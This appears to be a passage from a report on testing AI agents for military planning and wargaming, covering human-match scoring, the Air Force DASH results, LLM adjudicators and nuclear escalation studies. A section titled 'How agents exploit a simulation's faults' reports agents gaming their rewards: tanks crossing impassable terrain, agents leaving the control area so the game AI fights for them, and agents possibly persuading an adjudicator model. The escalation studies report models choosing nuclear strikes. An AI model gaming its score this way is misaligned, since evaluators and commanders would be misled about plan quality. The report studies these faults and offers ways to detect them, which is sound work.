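*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, with groups of students in four crisis simulations. The simulations concerned Taiwan, the Arctic, the Middle East and a wildfire in the United States. Each group played one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action each round. The models received the same briefings and choices as the students. In the first round, they chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent in the second round.

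The second-round figures are about what guessing would produce, since each choice had three to six options and a random pick would match 17 to 33 per cent of the time. But the drop may be due more to the procedure than to the models. The students heard and discussed the first-round results before choosing again. Under the published prompt, a model gives its choices for both rounds in one reply, so the models apparently made their second choices without knowing those results.

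Solopova and colleagues also report that all six models justified their choices mostly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, and seldom gave openly adversarial reasons. Yet the models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and the students escalated too. A model can evidently escalate while giving conciliatory reasons, which matters if it is playing an adversary whose leaders think in terms of coercion.

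Students are a weaker standard than national security experts, but even with expert players the comparison would need a measure of how often two groups of players agree with each other. Without one, readers cannot tell whether 54 per cent is high or low. Suppose 20 officers respond to the loss of the bridge in the river-crossing example, and 12 move to the ford, five stay and three withdraw. Two officers picked at random would agree in (12 × 11 + 5 × 4 + 3 × 2) / (20 × 19), or about 42 per cent of cases. An agent that moves to the ford in every run would agree with a random officer 60 per cent of the time. It would therefore agree with the officers more often than they agree with each other, even though it would never stay or withdraw, as eight of the 20 did.

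An agent can therefore score well on average agreement by making typical choices. A commander who used this agent to forecast the enemy's response would plan only for a move to the ford. The evaluator also has to compare the spread of decisions, by running the agent many times and checking whether it makes the less common choices about as often as human commanders do.

### Can a model be as odd as a person?

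Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever replace experts in matrix wargames, in which players argue about what their actions would achieve. Cohen argues that human players bring grudges against the facilitator and preferences among the other players. They also forget things, whereas a model draws on more information than even the best-informed official. In Cohen's view, humans understand winning differently too, because they ultimately play for the survival of the people or states they represent, while a model works towards whatever goal it is given. More broadly, Cohen claims that even a model that mirrored human decision-making would fail to capture "how weird people are".

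Survey research strongly supports this about individuals. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examined four collections of answers that language models had given on behalf of particular people. In all four, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the models. In one collection, the same people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61 per cent of the variation around the average answer was stable, and the other 39 per cent was unpredictable noise. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, such as whether a person likes jazz. The models recovered about a tenth of it, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent.

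The models' answers were also too alike. In three of the four collections, the standard deviation of their answers was typically between half and two-thirds of that of the human answers. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes the same tendency as acting like an "average persona". Better models may not fix this, because the research reviewed in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) suggests that models become more deterministic as they become more capable. Ahn and colleagues found that further training on human answers widened one model's spread from 63 to 93 per cent of the human level, but its answers then reflected less of what was specific to each person.

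The best reply to Cohen is that many wargames do not need to simulate a particular individual. A planner who wants to know the range of plausible responses to a blockade needs the right mix of decisions, regardless of which simulated admiral makes each one. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models reproduced several group-level patterns in how people update their beliefs, but concluded that every new use has to be checked against human data. Human players also bring the wrong quirks, since a retired American colonel's grudge against the facilitator is no guide to how a foreign general would behave. Designers can imitate some human limits by hiding information that a commander would not have or dropping old reports from the agent's record, though Cohen fairly points out that it is unclear what pattern of forgetting they should copy.

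This reply answers the objection for forecasts of a range of decisions, provided that someone has compared the spread of the agent's decisions with human data. It does not justify using a language model to predict what one named leader will do, or to show a sponsor how a group of officials argues its way to a decision. The simulated teams were unnaturally harmonious, which suggests that groups are at least as hard to imitate as individuals. Cohen's "ever" goes further than the evidence, which covers only the models and methods that researchers have tried.

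### Matching an algorithm to one decision-maker

A commander may also want an agent that decides as they would. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started its In the Moment programme to measure how closely an algorithm matches a trusted human in decisions that have no agreed right answer (DARPA, 2022). The programme studied medical triage, in which a medic decides whom to treat first. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate such decisions to the algorithm.

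Researchers describe each decision-maker by a few attributes, tendencies that should persist from one case to the next. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) took its attributes from earlier studies and interviews with triage experts, and labelled the possible answers in each scenario as high or low on an attribute such as risk aversion. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) used personality tests and short scenarios called probes to assess attributes. One attribute was the priority a medic gives to saving the largest number of lives. The probes for this attribute showed two casualties and offered five courses of action, and a medic who scored high would favour patients likely to survive over the most badly hurt.

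Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario. They used far fewer, and smoothed each person's answers into a curve showing how likely that person was to make each kind of decision. A single average had worked badly in an earlier test, where even algorithms built to match their targets perfectly tended to score only 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1.

**Calculating the match.** The alignment score compares the person's curve with the algorithm's, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

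D = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

P and Q are the two distributions of decisions, M is their average, and H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the decisions are. With entropy in bits, D is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. As a simplified example, suppose a medic has two options and chooses to save the larger number in 80 per cent of probes. The divergence from the medic is about 0.01 for an algorithm that makes that choice in 70 per cent of probes and about 0.28 for one that makes it in 20 per cent.

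This divergence score can be zero even when the medic and the algorithm disagree on every case, for example if each chooses the larger number in five of ten cases but never in the same five. Cohn and colleagues later switched to a method that compares answers to individual probes. They collected a larger group's answers to each probe, worked out how likely each answer was at each level of an attribute, and used this to estimate the level of a new person or algorithm.

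*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, a contractor on the programme, describes an algorithm that uses these profiles. A language model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute, and a simple calculation then selects the option whose ratings are closest to the target. If a medic's target for saving the larger number of people is 0.8 and the options are rated 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, the algorithm picks the one rated 0.7. Because the language model only rates the options, it is easier to see whether a bad decision came from a wrong rating or a wrong target.

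### What the programme found about trust

In the first structured experiment by Cohn and colleagues, 32 military and civilian medical workers rated anonymous decision-makers without knowing that some were algorithms. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute tested, lives saved or patients' quality of life afterwards. The researchers then made the scenarios clearer, added estimates of injury severity, and showed participants the options the decision-maker rejected. In the next study, alignment predicted trust and delegation for lives saved but not for quality of life. When the researchers rescored the same data with their new scoring method, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. Because they developed that method after seeing the disappointing result, the quality-of-life finding needs confirmation with new participants.

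Later evidence is better, though it concerns other attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, tested 64 military medical personnel, mostly combat medics. The attributes included how far a medic favours patients from the same unit and how far the medic considers a patient's responsibility for the situation. Each participant saw decisions by three algorithms: one matched to their profile, one matched to a very different profile, and one unadjusted. Participants tended to trust better-aligned algorithms more, with correlations of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once. When choosing between the matched and unadjusted algorithms, they chose the matched one 85 per cent of the time.

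The two results are compatible, though they sound very different. A correlation of 0.23 means that alignment accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings. In a forced choice, a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. The choice also shows only which algorithm people preferred, and a medic who preferred one might still want to make the decision personally. Even so, 85 per cent is the programme's target for its second phase, up from 60 per cent in the first, according to Kitware.

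A commander may trust an agent that makes bad decisions. A commander at the river, for example, might dislike losing vehicles so much that he would leave half the brigade on the near bank rather than risk a fight for the ford. An agent matched to his profile would make the same choice, and he would probably trust it more for doing so, but the brigade would not reach the eastern road. DARPA starts from the premise that difficult decisions may have no agreed right answer, but some decisions can still be wrong. Two medics can reasonably disagree about which of two patients to treat first, though either would be wrong to treat someone who is already dead.

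The results may not carry over to command. Cohn and colleagues expect the method to suit rules of engagement as well as command and control, but their experiments covered only triage, and the programme's next subject is cyber defence. A cautious commander may also order a reckless attack because it is necessary to achieve the purpose, whereas an agent given only the commander's profile would hold back.

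Anyone who wants to match an agent to a commander should collect the commander's decisions in similar tactical problems, because a description of character probably adds little. In survey research by Ahn and colleagues, people's earlier answers to the same questions were far more informative than detailed personas. For the river crossing, this means giving the commander several dozen short problems about crossings, losses and delays, and setting some aside to test the agent. The evaluator should then score the agent's answers twice, once against the commander's choices and once against the written intent. If the agent copies a choice that breaks the intent, the commander has to decide whether the choice or the written intent was wrong.

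## Checking that the agent's plans would work and that the simulation can show it

An agent can match its commander's intent, and even the commander's own habits, and still propose a plan that fails. In the river-crossing example, moving to the ford was the right decision when the enemy destroyed the bridge, but the plan has no slack, because the 220 waiting vehicles need the full two hours before the deadline to cross. If the ford can take only 100 vehicles an hour instead of the assumed 110, 20 vehicles will still be on the near bank at 18:00.

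### Four ways for a plan to fail

A plan can break the rules of the game or require something physically impossible. It can be possible but tactically unsound, meaning that a competent enemy would defeat it or that it wastes forces for no gain. It can also succeed in the simulation only because the simulation is wrong.

| Failure | Example at the ford | What can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | A company moves twice in one turn | Software, if someone has written the rules as code |
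| Physically impossible | All 220 vehicles cross in one hour | Software, if its figures for terrain and vehicles are right |
| Tactically unsound | The whole battalion crosses first, leaving nobody to guard the waiting vehicles | Experts, helped by runs against several kinds of enemy |
| Works only because the simulation is wrong | Tanks cross where the real river bed is too soft | A changed simulation, a second simulator or a measurement, and an expert who thinks to ask |

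Software should check the plans first, because it can go through thousands of them and leave the experts free to judge tactics. But if the simulation's terrain file wrongly marks a crossing as passable, a checking program that uses the same file will approve the crossing too. The evaluator should give the program data from a separate source where possible.

### DASH-2: fast plans, some of them wrong

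The US Air Force has published several comparisons of machine and human plans from its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments. In each sprint, software teams have about two weeks to build a tool for part of battle management, which means directing aircraft, weapons and sensors during a fight. Military crews then try the tools in a simulated battle. After the first sprint, in April 2025, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

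At DASH-2 in July 2025, the tools had to match the best available weapon system to a target. Six companies and one Air Force team took part. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds.

Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Days later, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all the software's plans were viable. His example, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a weapon with an infrared sensor matched to a target in cloudy weather.

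Both accounts can be true, because a tool with the same error rate as the staff makes more errors in total if it writes more plans. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), two companies each generated over 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single fix would have raised that to more than 90 per cent. If 70 per cent of a batch of 6,000 are valid, someone has to find 1,800 bad solutions, and at 90 per cent there are still 600 to find.

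A tired officer could easily miss that a plan uses an infrared weapon that would have to see through cloud. Once the data include cloud cover, a simple rule can reject every such use. Experts are often most useful when they first find a fault of this kind, because developers can then write a rule that checks every later plan for it.

The claims about speed are also hard to compare. Eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes. Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold difference by dividing each time by the number of plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, put the difference at 16-fold. An evaluator has to define what counts as one plan and when timing ends, which for a commander should be after someone has checked the plan.

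### DASH-3 and the 97 per cent

In September 2025, the tools had to write whole courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel and routes. American, Canadian and British crews worked on the same kinds of problem, from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel. Henley reports that the best tool reached 97 per cent "viability and tactical validity". Humans took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid.

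Neither Henley's account nor Ohlund's later interviews explain who judged the plans, how many there were, or what scale was used. Readers therefore can't tell whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine, or whether they agreed with one another. The scale could matter a great deal, since the officers at Fort Benning passed or failed the same simulated soldiers depending on the scale they used.

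The phrase "viability and tactical validity" also combines two kinds of failure. Suppose 52 of 100 human plans failed. If 40 of them sent a missile beyond its range, a simple range checker would have caught most of the failures, and the crews might not have needed an AI planner. The checker would have helped very little if those 40 had failed because of poor tactics. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund said that the crews often forgot or misremembered what they had read, which makes it plausible that most failures were range errors. A future experiment could test this by giving one group of crews a range checker but no AI planner.

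The number of plans is probably a smaller problem. Even if the human figure came from only 25 plans (12 valid) and the machine figure from 33 (32 valid), the 95 per cent intervals would be 30 to 67 per cent and 85 to 99 per cent. Chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap, unless the plans came from a few problems and shared the same mistakes.

The comparison also favours the machines because it compares the best of seven teams' tools with a general figure for humans. If all seven tools had a true validity of 80 per cent and the judges scored 30 plans from each, the best would score about 89 per cent on average, by luck. Selection cannot explain the whole difference, because if every tool had been only as good as the crews, at 48 per cent, the best of the seven would have averaged about 60 per cent. The winning tool was therefore probably better than the typical crew under these conditions,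 but by less than the published gap. The Air Force could settle the matter by publishing all seven scores and testing the winner again on new problems.

The conditions were hard on the crews. Ohlund said the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems involving several services, under time pressure, with unclassified approximations of the data they normally use. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, including the commander's intent, but the winning company had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the narrative parts for its tool. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operations. Writing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

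The simulation did not fully model weather. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* quotes the commander of the squadron that hosted the experiment, who thought weather was perhaps difficult to code for. Staff added its effects by hand, announcing that an airfield had closed or a flight was late, a practice known as white carding. A tool can respond well to a closed airfield and still send an infrared weapon against a target under cloud. The 97 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that the developers had eliminated the kind of mistake the general described after DASH-2.

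Older research shows how much more evaluators can report about their judges and their precautions against bias. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes an experiment from the early 2000s with CADET, a program that turned a rough battle plan into a detailed schedule. Nine serving officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded plans for five brigade attacks. The researchers gave the machine's and the human plans the same visual style and assigned them to judges at random. The grades differed very little, though a small difference does not establish that the plans were equally good. CADET took about 20 minutes and the human staff about 16 person-hours.

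Publishing the details of a test makes it more informative, even when the test is very small. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian fighter pilots rated 15 answers from three language models on a five-point scale. On one question, two models each averaged 4.67 and the third averaged 4.00. With only three pilots, readers can work out that the gap is two points in total, far too little to rank the models.

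### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force connected three tools, each from a different team, in an experiment called MASH. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second ranked the weapons or other means for doing it, and the third added the supporting forces. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis was still under way and that initial trends showed much faster decisions.

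Connecting tools creates a new way for plans to fail, because each tool builds on the previous one's output. If three connected tools are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). An evaluator therefore has to test the tools together as well as separately.

In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley calls the operators "expert evaluators" and reports that the quality of the plans increased remarkably in the second week, but gives no figure for validity. One captain said that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that with the tool they completed five or six. The team also had a week of practice by then, which could explain some of the improvement. The developers sat behind the operators and changed the software in response to their comments,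 so the operators were judging tools they had helped to shape.

Another DASH followed in July 2026, according to a photograph caption in Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026). The tools again recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action. The article reports that experienced operators designed the scenarios, which included changes to the rules of engagement during play. Software showed crews and developers how each run was progressing, with and without the new tools.

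The September announcement of the results contained no figures for accuracy or validity. Process measures can show that a crew finished sooner or skipped a step, but not whether its plan would have worked. Ohlund said the crews now face ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic, and they also make any future validity figure depend more on who the judges are.

### When a language model runs the game

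In the DASH experiments, the tools wrote plans for a separate simulation. Some wargames instead use a language model to apply the rules and decide what happens. In those wargames, the model's errors affect the evidence about every plan.

In Frontlines of Rasputitsa, a wargame the NATO Joint Warfare Centre held in November 2025, language models playing alone told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. When they helped human players in the second phase, they were good at explaining the rules but less accurate at applying them. A third phase repeated the cooperative game with the rules in a structured format, and the models followed them better and gave clearer rulings.

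A coherent story is therefore poor evidence that a game followed its rules. A model can convincingly describe a battalion running out of fuel, then let it advance 30 kilometres on the next turn. An evaluator could estimate the error rate by drawing 100 moves at random from the record and checking that each was legal and that the model deducted the right supplies and used the right table for the result. Ordinary code could do many of these checks, and could replace the language model wherever a rule has only one correct answer. Some of the improvement in the third phase could have come from experience with the game.

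Officers at the US Army's Command and General Staff College checked an AI adjudicator's rulings during a wargame. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes the game, held on 12 November 2025, in which two groups of 16 officers planned a campaign in the Pacific. Each turn, they entered their units' tasks and locations in a spreadsheet. The model had access to the scenario, doctrine, descriptions of the enemy and tables of missile effectiveness. It replied with 800 to 1,200 words on losses, positions and supplies. The officers then held a "validation huddle" of 60 to 90 seconds and made corrections before the next turn.

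They lowered the model's optimistic estimates and made the enemy more lethal when the model underestimated how many missiles would arrive together. They also stopped supply bases from moving without orders and restated the situation to the model when its record grew too long. The model also helped them on the sixth turn by identifying a fuel shortage that the officers planning supply had missed.

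A 1,000-word report takes four minutes to read at 250 words a minute, much longer than the huddle lasted. The check may have been more thorough than this comparison implies, because turns lasted 15 to 25 minutes and the officers could read the report beforehand or divide it between them. An evaluator could test the huddle better by planting known errors in some reports, such as a sunk ship that fires again. If the evaluator plants ten errors and the officers find six, the officers are missing about 40 per cent of such errors.

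The published corrections mostly made the friendly side's prospects worse, and they include no example of officers correcting a model that was too pessimistic. The model may have erred in only one direction, as an earlier adjudicator at the college did. But officers who expect optimism may look harder for it, so the planted errors should favour each side equally often.

Two faculty members and four students wrote the article, and they want the method to become standard in the college's planning exercises. They report nine turns in under three hours, compared with one or two for groups without AI. The nine appear to be the total for both groups, which would mean four or five turns each. They count the nine turns as equivalent to 900 because the model tried hundreds of random variations in each turn. Random variations cannot correct a mistaken assumption they all share, so a model that underestimates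 enemy missiles will probably do so in all 900.

### How agents exploit a simulation's faults

An agent that learns by trial and error may find faults in a simulation that nobody else has noticed. It can't distinguish a clever tactic from a programming fault, because both raise its score. Training also gives it many chances to find faults. Goecks and colleagues trained an agent on 212,000 simulated battles in OpSim, a military planning simulator. If an agent triggers a fault once in every 10,000 battles, it will do so about 21 times in that much training. Each time the fault earns points, training reinforces the behaviour that triggered it.

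The same researchers found a military example in TigerClaw, the scenario later used to test COA-GPT. The scenario depends on a wadi, a desert river bed that is impassable except at a few crossing points. In early experiments, an agent discovered a fault that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain. Goecks and colleagues write that researchers often miss such faults during training and find them only by carefully examining the trained agent's behaviour. A successful exploit raises the agent's score, so researchers cannot rely on the score to detect the fault.

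*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar surprise, recalled by the researcher Jakob Foerster. Agents were learning to win small battles in StarCraft II, and their rewards were rising as the team had hoped. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI, which was fairly competent, then fought for them. The team fixed this by changing how the boundary worked. In another case, agents playing hide-and-seek removed a ramp from the game by pushing it into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall.

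A simulation learned from data is vulnerable in the same way. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that practised inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. It found a way of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting, which would fail in the real game. A language model that adjudicates a wargame is also a learned simulation, in this case of war. An agent trained on its rulings might learn to use phrases that persuade the model instead of making plans that would win battles, though none of these cases tested that.

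Agents that never train on a simulation can still benefit from its faults if someone uses the simulation to choose among their plans. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 plans, and the simulation normally scores plans between 0 and 100. Just ten of the 1,000 plans trigger a fault that adds 150 points to their scores. A commander who asks for the ten best plans will receive those ten. This becomes more likely as the tool generates more plans.

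### How to find a plan that depends on a fault

The easiest method is to check the record of each run automatically. A program can compare every vehicle's position with a separate terrain map and report any tank inside a cliff or outside the playing area. This would have caught the armour on impassable terrain and the agents that left the StarCraft II control area, but the program can find only the kinds of impossible event it has been written to look for.

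**Changing the simulation.** The evaluator can vary one assumption at a time within a range that experts consider plausible, such as how fast units cross the ford or how accurate enemy artillery is. A sound plan's success rate should fall gradually as conditions worsen. If a tiny change cuts the rate from 90 to 10 per cent, the plan may depend on a fault in the simulation, or it may have no slack, like the two-hour crossing.

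The enemy's behaviour is one of these assumptions. In some of the TigerClaw experiments, the enemy followed the same script in every battle, so an agent could learn the script instead of learning to fight. Goecks and colleagues recommend varying the terrain, forces and locations during training, but consider how much variety is enough an open question. In *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026), Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, raises a similar concern about the service's own wargames, saying that adversaries "may think differently than we do".

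**Replay the plan in a second simulator.** The evaluator should also replay a plan by human officers, because the second simulator may just be harder. Here are invented results for 50 runs of each plan:

| Plan | Successes in first simulator | Successes in second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 46 | 12 |
| Officers' | 35 | 31 |

The officers' plan does almost as well in the second simulator, so the second is not much harder in general. The agent's plan loses 34 of its 46 successes, which means it relies on something the two simulators treat differently. An expert then has to find out what that is and which simulator is right, because the fault could be in the second one.

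Goecks and colleagues built TigerClaw in both StarCraft II and OpSim, which would suit this test, but they trained a separate agent in each, with different information and controls. They did not report replaying one agent's plan in the other simulator. Most evaluators will find it easier to transfer the orders to a second simulator than to transfer the agent. Agreement between two simulators is also misleading when they share a mistake. If both use the same incorrect handbook figure for the ford's capacity, the plan can succeed in both simulators and fail at the real river.

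**Experts should inspect surprising wins.** Before the runs, the evaluator should define a surprising win, for example one with fewer losses than in any human run. In OpSim, the trained agent lost 0.4 units on average and destroyed 8.4 enemy units, while a commander that followed rules written by military experts lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4. Goecks and colleagues examined the agent's behaviour and found that it fought only with its most lethal armoured and infantry companies and kept vulnerable units out of the battle. This is a credible tactical explanation, but an expert would still want to know whether the simulation made those companies too strong.

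The experts should also watch a few ordinary wins, since an agent can exploit a flaw in the simulation without getting an unusually high score. They should watch the whole run rather than read a summary, because "crossed the river and destroyed the enemy" could describe a brilliant attack or one that worked only because the simulation let tanks drive through a cliff.

### Checking the simulation itself

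These methods start from a suspicious plan, but the evaluator should also examine the simulation directly by listing each assumption that affects the result and its source. For example, in the StarCraft II version of TigerClaw, Goecks and colleagues took unit speeds from the scenario's operations order and weapon ranges from public sources. They estimated how much damage each unit could cause and survive, choosing values that kept the fight challenging for both sides. Most units had only one weapon, although a real company has several. The researchers acknowledged that they would need wargaming experts to help make the units more accurate.

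These choices are reasonable for research on learning methods, but they would be a poor basis for telling a commander that one plan loses fewer vehicles than another, because the losses depend directly on the estimated values. The evaluator could rerun both plans with the damage values 30 per cent higher and then 30 per cent lower, and recommend a plan only if it loses fewer vehicles each time.

Simulations lack some important features because nobody knows how to represent them. Losey quotes Niewood as saying that the fog of war, the confusion and uncertainty of combat, is "not something we really know how to incorporate", even for friendly forces. StarCraft II has a setting called fog of war, but it only hides what a player's units cannot see. Real headquarters also receive reports that are late, contradictory or false. If an agent gets accurate reports immediately, a finely timed plan can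 look safer than it is. The evaluator can delay reports by ten minutes, drop one in five and falsify a few, then compare how much the agent's results and the officers' results worsen.

Niewood hopes that AI personas of commanders and operators will help to simulate this confusion. They might, but each persona would be another model that someone has to validate.

Where real measurements exist, the evaluator should compare the simulation with them before testing any agent. Suppose army engineers have timed three exercises at similar fords and recorded 85, 95 and 105 vehicles an hour. The simulation's figure of 110 is higher than all three. In the two hours after 16:00, between 170 and 210 of the 220 waiting vehicles would cross the real ford, so the plan that everyone accepted would have left at least ten behind.

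At 95 vehicles an hour, the crossing takes about two hours and 19 minutes and has to start by 15:41. The enemy destroyed the bridge at 15:30, and under its instructions the agent must wait ten minutes for an answer before acting alone. After that wait, it would have one minute to travel four kilometres and secure the ford. The commander would have to shorten the wait or accept a later crossing, and the evaluator would have to rewrite the anomaly, because the response that earns credit would no longer get the brigade across in time.

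## Repeating runs to find escalation and inconsistency

Suppose the evaluator corrects the ford's capacity, rewrites the anomaly and runs it again, and this time the agent gets the brigade across without firing into the town. One good run is weak evidence, because a language model's output is partly random and the agent may decide differently the next time it receives the same reports. It might, for example, shell the town in one run out of 50.

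### How many runs it takes to see a rare act

Say the agent takes a grave step, such as ordering fire into the town, in 2 per cent of runs. The chance that it doesn't do so in any of 20 runs is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

Twenty runs, the number that the Snow Globe experiment gave each pairing of hawks and doves, would therefore miss the problem 67 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the evaluator needs

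n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3,

which means 149 runs.

| True rate of the grave act | Chance that 5 runs miss it | Chance that 20 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 29 |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 98% | 90% | 598 |

It is hard to tell how common the act is from seeing it once. If it happens in 3 of 150 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate is 0.7 to 5.7 per cent. If the true rate is 2 per cent, a headquarters that used the agent 50 times would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one such act.

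These runs all replay the same situation because the evaluator needs to see how much the agent's decision varies when nothing else does. They would not count as independent evidence in a test of whether the agent follows intent across many anomalies, and 149 clean runs at the ford are very weak evidence of what it would do at another river.

### The early escalation experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight agents, all using the same language model, each lead an invented country. On each of 14 turns, the agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations (no crisis, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

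All the models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the course of the game in any situation. Escalation was often sudden, and in some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never took a nuclear action, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 occasionally did. These models are long obsolete, but the experiment still shows that some measures can hide a rare act.

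In the situation without an initial crisis, nuclear actions made up only 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions. But each game contained nearly 600 actions, so there were 1.2 nuclear actions per game on average. The average doesn't show whether most games had one or a few games had many. An evaluator should therefore report the share of runs that contain a grave act, as well as the share of all actions that are grave.

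A combined score can hide even more. Rivera and colleagues gave a nuclear action 60 points and a de-escalating action −2, so 30 de-escalating actions would cancel out a nuclear strike. They avoided this problem by also counting the most severe actions separately.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in a more elaborate game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

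In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The most accommodating action any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of actions taken.

GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline and in all eight in games with one. This gap is unlikely to be luck, but the games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes on the 19th, which an evaluator who stopped the game after ten turns would have missed.

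The 95 per cent figure depends on a loose definition of "tactical use", which covers every action numbered 450 or higher on Payne's ladder. Two of these actions are threats: targeting major cities while demanding surrender (850), and preparing a strategic strike as a final warning (950). Applied literally, the threshold counts both as nuclear use. King's College London's own summary, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for games in which models threatened nuclear strikes.

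The game also simulated accidents by giving each choice at the nuclear level a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being replaced with an action one to three steps higher. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that the published totals mix them with the models' own choices. The objection is fair, because Payne's table shows GPT-5.2 reaching all-out nuclear war in 14 per cent of its appearances when, as Payne clearly states, accidents caused both cases. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and tactical strikes in the other. Gemini chose all-out war once. Claude never chose it in 14 appearances, but that is compatible with a true rate as high as 19 per cent.

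The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action usually gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. In one scenario, both leaders were told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". The experiment is good evidence that these models will use or threaten to use nuclear weapons under such pressure, but much weaker evidence of how they behave without it.

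No one appears to have published a full replication of Payne's game. The closest is League and Dawson's border crisis game, in which AI players avoided war until the designers gave one side an explicit objective. The players described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list, so the game differed from Payne's in at least two ways that could explain the result.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) disputes the meaning of such games more than their results. It calls wargaming with only AI players a category error, but that objection matters little here because anyone testing an AI commander wants data about the model, not about human leaders. Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos" but that models already advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*,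 2026).

### The same question, asked again or in other words

Most escalation studies let the model choose from a list, which makes its answers easy to compare, but real orders are free text. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) asked models for free-text decisions in a crisis and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. For most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could alter the answers more than random variation between runs did. Some of the recommended courses of action had almost nothing in common.

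Developers can reduce the random variation with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, an agent will usually repeat its answer to an identical prompt, so it can look consistent in a test that never rewords the order. The inconsistency then appears in use, when another staff officer words the order differently.

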